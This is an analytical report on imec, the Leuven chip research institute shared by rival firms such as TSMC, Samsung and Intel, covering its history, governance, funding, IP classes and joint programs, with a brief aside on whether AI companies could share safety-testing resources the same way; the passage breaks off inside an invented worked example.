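# Imec and neutral research institutes shared by competing firms

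## What imec is and why rival chipmakers share it

Imec, originally short for Interuniversity Micro-Electronics Center, is a non-profit research institute for chip technology in Leuven, Belgium. Competing chipmakers, including TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States, pay it to develop manufacturing methods that they all expect to need some years later, and send their own engineers to work there. None of them owns imec, and each has its own contract with it.

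A *neutral research institute* is a research body that rival firms pay and use but do not own or run, and that sells no product in competition with them. Imec is the leading example. In *IP Models to Orchestrate Innovation Ecosystems*, Leten, Vanhaverbeke and colleagues (2013) call imec a "non-player orchestrator" because it organises the joint work but does not sell in the end markets. They argue that firms are willing to discuss their technology plans openly with imec because it does not threaten their sales. Two of the five authors held senior posts at imec, and the interviews were with imec's managers, so the study is a good guide to how the model is supposed to work but a weaker one to what the paying companies think of it.

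The alternative is a *members' consortium*, a joint research body that its member firms fund and govern. The standard example is Sematech, an industry-led American consortium. The Department of Defense was to give it $500 million over five years, and industry was to match that sum, according to *Implementing the CHIPS Act* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

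### Who makes a chip

A chip is a piece of silicon that carries transistors, which are tiny switches, and the wiring between them. A chip factory, or fab, builds the circuit up in layers on a round slice of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, it lays down a thin film, coats it with a light-sensitive material (photoresist), projects a pattern onto the coating, and etches the pattern into the film. A *process generation*, or node, is a complete recipe for doing this at a given fineness, including the machines, materials and design rules it needs. The industry labels generations in nanometres, though the labels have long since stopped being measurements. In 2003 the next generation was 45 nm, and imec now works on those below 2 nm. The pace of new generations comes from Moore's law, the observation by Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about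 every two years.

Few companies cover more than a part of chip production. Intel designs chips and makes them in its own fabs. TSMC is a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm are "fabless", meaning they design chips and have foundries make them. Equipment makers such as ASML of the Netherlands build the machines used in fabs, while chemical and materials firms supply the wafers and photoresist. Software companies sell the programs engineers use to design circuits, and other contractors package and test the finished chips.

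All of these trades take part in imec's research, often in the same program. Leten and colleagues found every one of them in its joint program on chip stacking, which began in 2008 and grew to 34 companies. A chipmaker wants the process itself, while a fabless firm mostly wants to know how the next process will change its designs. An equipment maker cares about how its own machine performs and would rather keep that information from other equipment makers.

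Competition in this industry is sharpest between companies in the same trade, such as two foundries or two makers of the same kind of machine, while a foundry and its machine supplier need each other. They also need each other's work to be ready on time. A new lithography machine, which prints the pattern on a chip, is of no use until somebody has a photoresist that works with it.

### Why the research outgrew single firms

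The most obvious reason for sharing is money. Many companies could afford early fabs, but the cost of an advanced one passed $1 billion once features shrank below 180 nm, as Leten and colleagues note. Research is expensive too, as EE Journal, an electronics trade publication, explained in 2011. The machines for a new process are not on the market until somebody has developed the process, so a company that wants to develop it has to buy early machines. Those machines will probably never be used in production, and the company will have to replace many of them for the next generation. If every chipmaker equips its own laboratory this way, the industry pays several times for much the same short-lived equipment.

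In 2011 these machines had seven- and eight-digit prices, and by 2024 the most expensive had a nine-digit price. Luc Van den hove, then imec's chief executive, said in an interview for CSIS's *Understanding imec* (2024) that one extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine cost on the order of half a billion dollars, and that no single company could drive all the research the technology needs. EUV machines print with light of 13.5 nanometres, which air absorbs, so the exposure has to take place in a vacuum. Van den hove had told Computable (2016), a Belgian computing magazine, that imec's laboratory ran around the clock because its machines, then worth about €1 billion, were too expensive to leave idle. A single firm's research laboratory would struggle to fill that many hours.

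Saving money is not the only reason chipmakers share imec. In 2013 Leten and colleagues named TSMC, Intel and Samsung as examples of companies that could still afford long-term applied research on their own. Imec now lists the same three first among its partners. Their reasons for joining matter to anyone who wants to copy the arrangement.

Besides sharing costs, rival chipmakers use imec to reduce risk. Van den hove told CSIS that so few companies remain at the leading edge that a wrong technical bet can do one of them enormous harm. A joint program lets a firm try a second and a third route cheaply while its own laboratory follows the first. Imec also helps the industry coordinate its timing. It draws up a technical roadmap, and makers of machines, materials and chips plan their work around it. A chipmaker with enough money can build its own laboratory, but it cannot so easily get dozens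 of independent suppliers, who also sell to its rivals, to prepare for the same change in the same year. For that reason, I would be surprised if cost-sharing alone had kept the largest firms in Leuven for twenty years.

What the firms share is *precompetitive research*: research far enough from a product that rivals gain more by sharing its cost than they lose by sharing its results. At imec this has a rough place in time. Leten and colleagues divide its work into three bands:

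| Distance from the market | Kind of research | Who does it with imec |
|---|---|---|
| 8–15 years | Basic | Universities; most companies find it too uncertain to pay for |
| 3–8 years | Applied, precompetitive | Many companies together |
| 2–3 years | Development | One company at a time |

The partners in the middle band give up exclusive rights to the joint results, and a competitor in the same program may learn them on the same day. In return, as EE Journal observed, they get the results much earlier and for much less money, and each can refine them further in-house.

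The years in the table are a rule of thumb, because precompetitive research depends on companies having a need in common. Every company at the leading edge needs better lithography, so they can study it together. A start-up with a single new device shares no such need with other companies, and imec works with it under exclusive terms. The boundary also varies by field, so precompetitive research has to be identified in each one before anyone can build an institute on it. Making transistors smaller suits joint work because the whole industry follows one roadmap. Research on adding new functions to chips, such as sensors, is closer to particular products and less predictable markets, and Leten and colleagues expected partners there to press for less sharing.

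### From a Flemish laboratory to an international one

Imec, now shared by rival chipmakers, grew out of an electronics laboratory at the Belgian university KU Leuven. Its founder, Roger Van Overstraeten (1937–1999), did his doctoral research at Stanford University from 1960 to 1963, while the first chip companies were growing nearby. He came home convinced that the technology had to be judged by the jobs and industry it created, according to KU Leuven's *Merksteen VI*, a history of the laboratory and of imec. In 1969 he and his team built the first Belgian cleanroom (a dust-free workshop) for making chips. During the 1970s, well before imec existed, the laboratory did paid development work for Belgian firms and for the American chipmakers Intel and National Semiconductor. Van Overstraeten and his colleague Hugo De Man then realized that chips with millions of transistors required more money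 and more disciplines than a university laboratory could provide.

The government of Flanders, Belgium's Dutch-speaking region, funded imec as part of a technology campaign it launched in 1982, called Third Industrial Revolution in Flanders (DIRV, from its Dutch initials). Van den hove recalled to Computable that the government wanted prestige projects to give the campaign some substance just as Van Overstraeten was seeking an investor for what he called a "superlab". Van Overstraeten won over Gaston Geens, the first head of the Flemish government. Imec's *Extremely small, profoundly big* recounts that others worried about the cost and doubted that so small a region could lead such a venture. Approval came at the end of 1983, and imec dates its foundation to 16 January 1984. It began with 70 employees, and its founder thought it might one day have work for 300.

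Most of imec's first team came from KU Leuven, which insisted on some distance from the new institute. Van Overstraeten had hoped to run the university laboratory and imec together, but the rector, De Somer, refused. He compared the bond between university and industry to a marriage that lasts only under the right contract, in which each side keeps the property it brought and the two share what they acquire together. Imec's later contracts with rival firms rest on much the same idea.

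Sources differ on what the founding cost. *Imec*, a study by Wessner, Howell and Sujai Shivakumar that CSIS published in October 2024, gives an initial investment of around $72 million by the government of Flanders. Van Assche (1986), writing in the magazine *Septentrion* when the centre was just starting work, gives about 2.5 billion Belgian francs, of which the European Regional Development Fund paid one sixth and the Flemish government the rest. At the rate Belgium later used to convert francs to euros, that is about €62 million, with a Flemish share of about €52 million. At $1.16 to the euro, €62 million is $72 million, so the two figures may well be the same sum, converted decades later. The franc figure is safer to use because it dates from the time and shows the European contribution, which the dollar figure leaves out.

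The Flemish government originally wanted imec to strengthen microelectronics in Flanders through projects 3 to 10 years ahead of industry's needs, carried out with local universities and companies. The circle of officials, investors and engineers behind imec had also set up Mietec, a chip plant in Oudenaarde, in 1983, with the Bell Telephone Manufacturing Company of Antwerp as industrial partner. KU Leuven describes Mietec as the only place in Belgium that has ever made chips in volume. But it employed only some 290 people in 1986, and it made custom chips, at first mainly for telephone equipment. An institute that works on the generation after next needs several companies that can use the results and pay for them. Flanders lacked that critical mass, as Wessner and Howell put it, so imec's leaders turned to companies and universities abroad.

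After forty years, Belgium still lacks an industrial pipeline for imec's research, according to De Decker and Loiseau's (2025) policy brief for the Egmont Institute in Brussels. Their finding suggests that such an institute may not be enough to build a local chip industry.

Within twenty years, imec grew from a regional laboratory into one where rival chipmakers from three continents shared a research line. Between 1992 and 1994 it started its first two Industrial Affiliation Programs (IAPs), joint research programs that each firm enters by its own contract with imec. By 2013, Leten and colleagues counted 587 companies that had taken part in at least one. In 2003 Samsung, Intel, Infineon, Philips and STMicroelectronics all joined imec's research on chips of 45 nm and below, and their backing allowed it to set up a research fab for the larger 300-millimetre wafers.

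Imec benefited from the lack of a home chip industry. Most large chip research centres are in places with one or more big chip companies, and tend to favour them, directly or indirectly. Van den hove told CSIS that imec had no such company "looking over our shoulders", and called this probably the most important reason for its success. He is not a disinterested source, and one case cannot prove the point. Imec also had decades of steady public money, without which a region with no chip industry would have had no institute. But the mechanism does not depend on his word, since Belgium had no sizeable chipmaker that Samsung could fear would get its results.

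### Imec in 2026

More than 6,500 people of over 100 nationalities now work at imec, according to its *Annual and sustainability report 2025*. Its partners include TSMC, Samsung and Intel, as well as equipment makers, materials suppliers and design houses. More than 600 companies take part in its research programs, by imec's own count. Its main asset is a pilot line, a small-scale production line for testing processes and machines before mass production. Imec's *About us* values the line at €3.5 billion. Imec also helps start-ups get chips designed and made, and has founded more than 120 companies. Patrick Vandenameele has been chief executive since the spring of 2026, when Van den hove handed over after almost seventeen years and became chair of the board.

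Competing AI companies could also share the computing power, secure access to models, test environments, tools and staff needed to study and test AI systems for danger. They could govern these shared resources themselves as a members' consortium, or pay a neutral institute that none of them controls. Which would serve safety better depends on whether the conditions that brought rival chipmakers to imec in Leuven also hold for AI companies, or whether someone can create them.

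## Who controls the institute and who pays for it

Imec has two main legal bodies, and neither has shareholders. Imec vzw is a non-profit association (abbreviated "vzw" in Dutch) that dates from 1984 and receives an annual grant from Flanders. Imec International is a foundation of public utility that heads a group of research centres and subsidiaries in Belgium, the Netherlands and the United States. Signumi's *IMEC International*, a company-register listing, dates the foundation to May 2009.

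The foundation works as the group's head office. Under imec's *Good Governance Charter*, it issues guidelines on business development, finance, staff and operations to the whole group, including the vzw. But the board of the vzw, a Flemish association, appoints the foundation's directors. This arrangement is meant to let imec open centres abroad and take foreign subsidies while those appointments stay under Flemish control. The two bodies share a chief executive and an executive board.

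A non-profit can make a profit as long as it pays none of it to owners. In 2025 the imec group made a profit of €139.7 million, helped by about €42 million from selling stakes in two start-ups. About €97 million of the profit belonged to imec and the rest to minority shareholders in its subsidiaries, several of which Flanders co-owns.

### Who sits on the boards

The vzw's members are individuals who represent parts of Flemish society. They approve the budget and the accounts, and they appoint and dismiss the directors. After the annual meeting of 24 April 2026 there were 23 members. Eleven were for the universities, one vote short of a majority. The other twelve were eight for Flemish industry, two for technical colleges, one for the trade unions and one for the Flemish government.

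The board has at least twelve directors, who serve renewable terms of three years. The members choose them from candidates put forward by three parties:

| Who proposes the candidates | Seats | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Members for the Flemish universities | 4 | At least one academic each from KU Leuven, Ghent University and the Vrije Universiteit Brussel |
| The board itself, advised by a nomination committee | At least 7 | At least four represent Flemish companies, or foreign companies with a research department in Flanders |
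| The Flemish minister for research and innovation | 1 | Goes to another independent director if the minister proposes nobody |

The 2024 CSIS study by Shivakumar and colleagues describes the board differently, with nine seats and three ministry appointees. The charter is more reliable, since the April 2026 list of directors matches its rules.

The vzw's board reserves no seats for partner firms, but the charter does not exclude them. A chip company with a laboratory in Flanders could supply one of the four company directors. To protect against conflicts of interest, the rules of conduct require directors to act in the association's interests rather than their employer's. A director with a conflicting financial interest must declare it, leave the room and abstain from the vote. However, that procedure does not apply to customary transactions on market terms, and a partner's ordinary research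 contract might well count as one.

A more practical safeguard is that the chief executive can negotiate and sign every research, development and licence agreement that fits within the approved budget, without involving the board. A director who worked for one chipmaker would therefore have no routine reason to see a competitor's terms. Nobody has had to test these rules against a dominant local chipmaker, because Flanders has none. An institute in a region with one would be wise to bar partners from its board outright.

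Imec publishes the names of the vzw's twelve directors but not their employers. The board's chair, Luc Van den hove, has a recorded tie to ASML, an imec partner that makes the EUV machines on which much of imec's research depends. In 2025, when he was imec's chief executive, the Belgian telecoms company Proximus, on whose board he sat, listed him as a member of ASML's Technology Board Committee. If he is still on the committee, the tie matters more to rival equipment makers than to TSMC or Samsung, which both buy from ASML.

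By imec's count, all 14 directors on the foundation's board were non-executive at the end of 2025, and nine were independent. The charter does not name the directors, so it doesn't show whether any of them works for a partner.

A director can be independent of the partners without being independent of management. Van den hove, until recently the chief executive, holds one of the seven seats for independent directors. He chairs the nomination committee, which advises on new independent directors and on the pay of the executives he used to lead, and he sits on the audit committee. His experience is useful to a new chief executive, but someone designing an institute whose board is meant to check management would not copy this arrangement.

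Flanders has one of the twelve directors on imec's board, plus two government delegates who attend board meetings without a vote. One delegate represents the innovation minister and the other the minister for finance and the budget. A 2009 Flemish decree allows them to appeal against the board's decisions in certain cases. The government can therefore slow imec down or object to a plan, but it cannot outvote the other directors.

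The partner firms influence imec by other means. According to Shivakumar and colleagues, researchers from the core partners (firms that join a whole set of programs) and university professors review every research project twice a year. Partners can also decline to renew their contracts, which bring in most of imec's income. So although imec is neutral between its partners, it depends on the industry as a whole and can hardly continue a program for long if no company wants it.

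### The agreement with Flanders

The Flemish grant comes under a multi-year agreement, the covenant, which requires imec to meet strategic and operational objectives, some of them expressed as "critical performance indicators". The current covenant was in its fourth year in 2025. Shivakumar and colleagues write that imec plans in five-year cycles, which the Flemish government reviews. If the covenant follows the same cycle, the two sides need a new one for 2027.

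For 2025 the grant was €160.2 million. Flanders let imec spend €88.3 million of it as it saw fit and tied the other €72.0 million to particular tasks. The largest was demonstrating complete systems, at €32.6 million, followed by research driven by user demand, at €16.5 million. Smaller sums went to start-ups, doctoral projects and joint work with university groups. Imec can carry unspent task money over to the next year.

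The free part depends on results. Imec booked it in full for 2025 because, according to its annual report, it had met every indicator. No outside body gave assurance on that report, and the targets may have been easy to meet. The covenant lets imec plan beyond a single budget year, and it lets Flanders cut the grant on agreed grounds without taking part in running the laboratory.

### From public money to partners' money

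Flanders paid most of the founding cost, but from the start it wanted imec to earn half its revenue from sources other than government. Shivakumar and colleagues report that imec reached that share in the mid-1990s and has stayed above it since. So even this successful institute needed about ten years of mainly public funding, and anyone planning a similar one should expect to need as much.

By 2022 the annual budget was around €800 million, according to Proximus. Shivakumar and colleagues put 2023 revenue at €941 million. Industry partners supplied 75 percent of it, or roughly €706 million. The remaining €235 million or so came from governments, with Flanders supplying 16 percent of revenue, the European Union 6 percent and other government programs 3 percent.

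Operating income then rose to about €1,034 million in 2024 and €1,216.9 million in 2025. Imec's accounts for 2025 divide it by type of income:

| Operating income in 2025 | € million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover, excluding public funding | 846.3 | 69.5% |
| Project subsidies | 159.8 | 13.1% |
| Flemish grant, the part used that year | 145.3 | 11.9% |
| Subsidies to the Dutch and Florida centres | 11.9 | 1.0% |
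| Other operating income | 45.0 | 3.7% |
| Remainder, not itemised | 8.7 | 0.7% |

The difference between the 69.5 percent and the 75 percent for 2023 is not an exact measure of any drop in industry's share, because turnover includes payments from all kinds of customers. Besides research partners, these include start-ups and universities that use imec's chip design and production services. Imec's income also includes contributions in kind, which it recorded at €119.3 million in 2025. Equipment makers in particular contribute machines and expertise instead of money.

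The public share is also somewhat larger than the subsidy lines show, because "other operating income" includes €37.1 million from a Belgian tax exemption on researchers' wages. With that added, public support came to about €354 million, or 29 percent of operating income.

Public money is now growing faster than partners' money, after decades in which the reverse was true, though the exact split between them is less clear. In 2025 turnover grew by 12.3 percent and total operating income by 17.7 percent, so turnover's share of that income fell from about 73 percent to 69.5 percent. The main reason for the shift is probably the European Chips Act, the EU's program to strengthen its chip industry.

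### What partners will not pay for

A company joins a research program because it expects to use the results within a few years, but imec also has to prepare the programs that will follow. Van den hove told CSIS that public support lets imec start work that is "probably too early for industry to finance". He described the institute's job as setting the roadmap for the next 10 to 20 years, which means investing before any partner has agreed to pay. The free part of the Flemish grant made up only about 7 percent of operating income in 2025, but it is well suited to this early work because no company or ministry had decided in advance what imec should spend it on.

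Public money also pays for buildings. A cleanroom lasts for decades, far longer than a partner's contract, and a firm that paid for one would probably expect some say over its use. Flanders gave €35.7 million for a new research facility in 2004 and €35 million towards a €75 million cleanroom in 2009. After the pandemic, Flemish recovery funds also paid for test facilities. EWI's *Nota aan de Vlaamse Regering* (2021), from the Flemish department for innovation, sought €20 million to start a facility at imec for testing AI hardware that runs on devices instead of in data centres.

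The large cleanroom that imec added in 2016 cost more than €1 billion with its equipment. Flanders supplied only a tenth of that, and over €900 million came from joint research with more than 90 companies. The public money helped to create the space in which the rest could be spent.

Public money can also cover the cost of guessing wrong about where the industry is going. In 2012 Flanders signalled that it would help pay for cleanrooms, estimated at €100 million, for wafers 450 millimetres across. The industry never agreed on that size, and imec used the project to extend its 300-millimetre facility instead. A chipmaker asked to finance the building alone would have had good reason to wait until its competitors committed.

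### The NanoIC pilot line

NanoIC, a pilot line for chips beyond the 2 nm generation, is imec's largest building project so far. The funding announced for it in May 2024 was €2.5 billion. Shivakumar and colleagues report that the European Chips Act and Flanders were to provide €1.4 billion of this and industry partners €1.1 billion. That makes the public share 56 percent, compared with about a tenth for the 2016 cleanroom.

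Imec is building the line in two phases. It has finished the first, an extension of an existing cleanroom, Fab 3, which is in full operation. The second is a new 4,000-square-metre cleanroom, Fab 4, which will bring the total cleanroom area to about 17,000 square metres. Imec has bought land next to its campus for Fab 4, and in 2025 it wrote off €7.7 million for a building there that it intends to demolish. The investment plan runs to 2029.

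The Flemish government, which otherwise funds imec through grants, is a co-shareholder in the company behind the new pilot line. This new limited company, imec EU Pilot Line NV, joined the group in 2024 with €187.6 million of capital from the government. Imec still includes it in its consolidated accounts as a subsidiary. In 2025 the company borrowed €58 million to cover the gap between its spending and its income.

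Governments pay more than half the cost of NanoIC, a line that chip companies can use for research, but the line also has a political purpose. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, has called imec essential to Europe's economic security and linked its work to reducing dependence on East Asia, where two of imec's three best-known partners have their headquarters. In 2008 imec declined to join projects under Eureka, a European research initiative, because it thought they often supported national champions. It later joined some of them to a limited degree. NanoIC involves far more money and would be much harder to withdraw from.

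### What Flanders gets in return

Critics of the imec model object that a region gains little by subsidising research for multinationals that have no factories there. Imec's own people have long taken this problem seriously. In *Tackling the paradox* (2004), Van Helleputte and Reid asked whether a research centre can reach world class and still carry out the regional industrial policy its government pays for. Their article is in imec's publications repository, so it should not be treated as an independent assessment.

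*Tackling the Paradox* framed the problem as one of intellectual property. Imec needs an international reputation and a critical mass of funding, and it obtains both by giving global partners rights to its results. Its government also wants those results to reach firms in the region. The article drew on an evaluation of how Flemish industry had commercialised imec's research, and it ended with instruments that policymakers could use to increase the local effect.

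If Flemish companies received results earlier or more cheaply than everyone else, Samsung or Intel would have less reason to pay the full program fee. Without that money, the institute would produce fewer results for anyone. But equal access is of limited use to Flanders, where few firms can use a process for making the most advanced chips.

The covenant now separates the two tasks. Flanders pays for start-up support and work with Flemish research groups through separate parts of the grant, so imec does not have to favour local firms within its international programs. This seems sensible, and other regions could copy it, but it does not guarantee enough good local projects. In 2025 imec used €11.5 million of the €16.5 million set aside for demand-driven research. Timing may explain part of that gap, since imec had already committed a further €23.6 million to projects under way.

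The best-known figures for the return on Flemish funding come from a 2020 analysis, which found that imec adds €7 of value to the Belgian economy and returns €3.70 in taxes for each euro the Flemish government puts in. It also found that each million euros creates 23 jobs at imec and 67 elsewhere in Belgium. Shivakumar and colleagues, who cite these results, call the analysis independent but do not describe its method or say who commissioned it.

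The study appears to credit every job at imec to the Flemish grant, even though the grant pays for only a small part of the institute. In 2025 imec had 3,564 people on its own payroll and used €145.3 million of Flemish grant money, which is about 25 jobs per million euros, close to the study's 23. The €7 figure may likewise come from counting all of imec's activity as the product of the subsidy, since imec's total income was about €6 for every Flemish euro in 2023 and about €8 in 2025.

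The return on public money depends partly on what would have happened without it. Imec might never have attracted its partners without Flemish support, which would be a reason to credit the grant with everything that followed. But Imec's engineers would otherwise have done other work, and Flanders could have spent the same sum on another laboratory, on its universities or on lower taxes. Shivakumar and colleagues report no comparison with these alternatives. Until someone makes one, the €7 measures only how much activity surrounds each Flemish euro, and another government cannot use it to predict what its own next euro would achieve.

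Imec's payroll is more solid evidence. Personnel costs were €426 million in 2025, nearly three times the Flemish grant used that year. Flanders has too few chip companies to generate turnover on imec's scale, so much of the difference must come from abroad, and most of it pays people who live and spend in Belgium. The region also gains trained researchers, orders for local suppliers and a share in the profits when start-ups succeed. The Swedish company Hexagon bought one of these start-ups, Septentrio, in 2025, and the sale produced a gain of €35.2 million. Flanders shares in that gain because it co-owns the subsidiary that held the stake, but control of Septentrio has moved to Sweden.

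## How contracts divide the results among rivals

A company that joins one of imec's Industrial Affiliation Programs (IAPs) pays part of the cost and, like its competitors in the same program, may use most of the results. Each company's contract with imec determines what it can keep to itself, mainly through the clauses about *intellectual property* (IP), which here means patents and confidential know-how.

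Imec does not seem to have published any of these contracts or its fees. The fullest account of the rules is the 2013 study by Leten and colleagues. Two of its authors were from imec. André Clerix ran the institute's patent portfolio and litigation, and Johan Van Helleputte had devised the IAP format in the early 1990s. They knew the rules better than any outsider could but had little reason to dwell on where the rules fail.

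### From first experiments to the next program

Work on an IAP begins years before any company pays for it. The program on 3D integration, which stacks chips to make denser circuits, grew out of discussions between imec's researchers, universities and companies. In 2005 the researchers began their own experiments and surveyed other laboratories' work to find the most promising approaches. They used the results to draw up a research plan, and the program opened in 2008. Imec alone bears the financial risk of this stage, because if no company signs, it has no fees to cover the work.

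The experiments also produced *background IP*, the knowledge and patents that a program draws on and that existed before it started. Imec's other background IP comes from doctoral research, basic research with universities and earlier programs. Imec licenses the important parts only selectively outside its programs, so for many companies joining a program is the practical way to get them.

Imec then negotiates with companies one at a time. Each contract defines the technical scope of the company's participation and its rights to the results. The companies do not have to agree with one another, and imec can start a program without waiting for all of them. The 3D program started once the first key partners had signed, and others joined later.

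A partner pays a one-time entrance fee and then a yearly program fee. These fees cover the background IP, the researchers and facilities, and the work of organising the program. In any such scheme, if latecomers pay the same as the founders and receive everything made so far, waiting is the cheapest way to join and nobody wants to sign first. Leten and colleagues do not say how imec prices late entry. A new institute could raise its entrance fee each year as results accumulate.

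Once a program is running, imec divides it into technical building blocks and puts one of its own employees in charge of each. The research teams meet every week or two. Twice a year, imec presents the new IP to the partners' senior managers and discusses with them whether to continue. Each contract specifies which meetings a company's employees may attend, so imec controls access to results through meeting attendance as well as licences.

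*Foreground IP* is the knowledge and patents that a program produces. In an IAP, it covers what imec's researchers and *residents* (employees whom partner firms post to imec) create there as part of the program, but not what a partner develops meanwhile in its own laboratory. Imec's *FAQ about Intellectual Property Rights (IPR)*, which deals with the institute's Flemish imec.icon projects, calls such parallel knowledge "sideground". Any joint program needs a rule for it, because a chipmaker is unlikely to stop its own work on a problem when it joins others to study it.

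The foreground IP of one program becomes background IP for the next, so imec needs the right to license results to future partners. Its contracts therefore give it rights to most foreground IP, whether or not its own researchers contributed. Imec may be the sole owner, a co-owner, or the holder of a licence that lets it grant further licences. A company that helps to invent something in one program accepts that a competitor may use it in a later one.

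Imec rarely turns these rights directly into cash. Leten and colleagues put its income from licensing, selling and spinning off technology at 1 to 2 percent of revenue, which in 2011 would have been €3 to €6 million out of about €300 million. It gives up a technology mainly when new programs have little need of it or when the market has caught up. For example, a company called EpiGaN was built on imec's mature technology for making power electronics from gallium nitride, a material that competes with silicon.

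### The four classes of results

Imec sorts foreground IP into classes labelled R0, R1, R1* and R2. The class decides who owns a result and who may use it.

| Class | Who makes it | Who owns it | Who may use it | Who pays | Who is shut out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Imec's researchers alone | Imec | Imec, and partners whose contracts cover it | All partners, through program fees | Companies outside the program, and partners whose contracts do not cover it |
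| R1 | Imec's researchers and residents together | Imec and the partners that contributed | The owners as they wish, and other partners whose contracts cover it | All partners, through program fees | Partners whose contracts do not cover it, and outsiders unless an owner licenses them |
| R1* | Imec and a partner that wants limits on sharing | Probably imec and that partner | The owners, and any partners outside the restriction | All partners, through program fees | Outsiders and selected partners, usually the contributor's competitors |
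| R2 | Imec's researchers, for one partner | That partner | That partner | That partner, in full | Everyone else, including imec |

Leten and colleagues define R1* by its limits on sharing and do not state who owns it, so the table lists the same ownership as for R1, which is an assumption.

Partners that did not help to make a result use it under a non-exclusive licence, so several companies can hold one. The licence is also non-transferable, so a holder cannot pass it to a company outside the program unless imec and the contributing partners consent. This could matter a good deal to a start-up that hopes to sell itself, because the buyer may not get the licences.

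The scope of a licence depends on the partner's business. A chipmaker needs results about manufacturing processes, but a fabless company's contract can omit most of them. Two partners in the same program may therefore have very different rights to its results.

Ryckaert and Van den Broeck (2008) write in *IMEC Industrial Affiliation Program (IIAP) as IPR model to set up nanotechnology research and patenting* that these rules aim to avoid "IP blocking" among partners. Blocking occurs when one company holds a patent that another needs in order to use its own work. Suppose Samsung's residents patented one step of a process at imec and Intel's residents patented the next. Without licences from each other, neither company could run the whole process. Under imec's rules, both companies may use both steps if their contracts cover them.

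Co-ownership gives a company more freedom than a licence does, because a co-owner of an R1 patent can license it to others. This weakens one of the safeguards. Leten and colleagues argue that non-transferable licences keep new technology inside the program, but a co-owner is apparently free to license the same technology to a company that never joined. A partner that wants to keep the technology from outsiders should ask for a limit on this freedom.

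Co-owners can also sue over a shared patent, which could leave imec in court against a company that pays it for research. Regularly suing its partners would soon undermine imec's neutrality. To prevent this, the contracts require a co-owner to seek an agreement with the suspected infringer first. If that fails and the co-owner sues, imec mostly stays passive, neither paying towards the case nor taking a share of any proceeds.

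R2 is private research done "in the margin of" a program. In the 3D program, for example, some partners asked imec to adapt a shared method of connecting stacked chips to their own processes and wafers. Imec and the partner agree on the content and terms of this research beforehand. A company that combines its R2 results with what it shares with others can end up with a set of rights that no competitor has. Leten and colleagues call this set the company's "IP fingerprint".

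A company's deal with imec can combine shared and private elements from the start. Tech Monitor's *IMEC and Sony sign research collaboration programs* reported that Sony joined an IAP and posted engineers to it for two years. Sony meant to use the results in its own wireless chips. Separately, imec agreed to transfer parts of an existing manufacturing process to Sony.

### Where sharing stopped in the low-K program

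Imec's program on low-K materials best illustrates the boundary between R1 and R1*. These materials insulate the conducting parts of a chip from one another. The partners included chipmakers and several companies that made equipment to deposit the materials. Each equipment maker used a different material composition, so the others could have learned how good its product was from the same measurements that helped it improve that product.

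All partners received R1, the general knowledge of how low-K materials work. Imec shared R1*, the data on a particular material's performance, only with the company that owned the material.

The equipment makers shared what they learned about the problem while still competing to solve it. A finding that held for every low-K material could go to everyone, but a measurement of how well one company's material insulated could not. I think other industries could use this distinction more easily than imec's rule of thumb about years from the market, because people can apply it to individual results.

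Leten and colleagues write that only the owner of each material received its data. If so, the program could not give chipmakers, the suppliers' customers, a comparison of all the materials on the same wafers under the same conditions. Chipmakers would have liked to see that comparison, and imec was well placed to make it, but suppliers might well have stayed away if chipmakers had been able to see it.

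General findings can also reveal an individual supplier's result. Suppose imec tested one material from each of two suppliers and told everyone the average result. Each supplier, knowing its own result, could double the average and subtract that result to get its rival's. This would be harder with ten materials. An institute with few suppliers in a field therefore has to check what its general findings reveal before it releases them as R1.

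### What the 3D program produced

By 2013 the 3D program had run for five years and had 34 industrial partners. The companies that would use stacked chips received results on design and manufacturing. Equipment makers received only results related to their own machines, and suppliers typically negotiated limits on who could see how their products performed. Most partners also secured an option for a limited amount of R2 work.

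The program depended very little on government money:

| Measure | 3D integration program, 2013 |
|---|---|
| Income from public funding | 2% |
| Income from suppliers | 14% |
| Income from other partners, such as foundries and fabless companies | 84% |
| Patent filings | 13 |
| Scientific papers | 74 |
| Team members on imec's payroll | 69% |
| Residents | 24% |
| Doctoral students | 7% |

Public money made up only 2 percent of this program's turnover, so the program covered nearly all its costs without it. By comparison, public grants made up about 15 percent of imec's revenue in 2011. But the 2 percent figure probably leaves out the three years of preparation, and it does not show who paid for the buildings. A new institute could not expect to run on 2 percent public money from the start.

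The suppliers' 14 percent is low for companies whose machines and materials the program needed. They received narrower rights, which is one reason to pay less. Suppliers also contribute equipment and expertise to imec, which the income figures may not fully count.

Thirteen patent filings are few for 34 companies over five years. Although a patent can have several owners, many partners probably got none. They paid mainly for the right to use results and the chance to learn of them early from the people doing the work. Leten and colleagues report that the partners used the IP in their own further research and in first production trials, but do not say whether any of it reached mass production.

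Who is on the team also affects who owns the results. When imec's employees invent something without a resident, the result is R0 and imec owns it outright. Imec employed 69 percent of the team, so much of the program's IP may be R0. A company that wants to own results and not just use them has a reason to send engineers.

There were more than five papers for every patent filing. Ryckaert and Van den Broeck list publication by researchers among the aims of imec's IP policy, and doctoral students could hardly work there without it. Publication also gives companies that paid nothing access to some results. The partners evidently accepted that, perhaps because a paper usually appears some time after the work and omits much of the know-how needed to repeat it.

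The program continued after the study. An undated award entry on the industry website 3D InCites describes imec's staff working on 3D integration beside engineers from industrial partners and suppliers. Imec had close to 3,500 people at the time of the entry, so it must date from some years after 2011, when imec had close to 2,000. Firms that thought the contracts unfair would have had time to leave, although the entry does not show which ones stayed.

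### An invented example

No IAP's accounts are public, so the following figures are made up. Suppose 12 companies join a program at the start and split its cost of €60 million a year equally. Ignoring the entrance fee, each pays €5 million. One of them, chipmaker A, also buys €2 million of R2 work, which brings its bill to €7 million and imec's income to €62 million.

In the first year the program has four results:

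- Imec's own staff develop a better cleaning step (R0).
- A resident from A and imec's researchers invent a new etching method (R1).
- Imec and machine maker D measure how well D's machine performs the new etch (R1*).
- Imec adapts the etching method to A's own wafers (R2).

| | Pays or receives | Owns | May use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker A | Pays €7 million | A share of the etching method, and all of its adaptation | The cleaning step, the etching method and the adaptation |
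| Chipmaker B | Pays €5 million | None of the four | The cleaning step and the etching method |
| Fabless company C | Pays €5 million | None of the four | Findings on how the etching method affects chip design |
| Machine maker D | Pays €5 million | A share of the measurements of its machine | Those measurements, and general findings about etching machines |
| Machine maker E | Pays €5 million | None of the four | General findings about etching machines |
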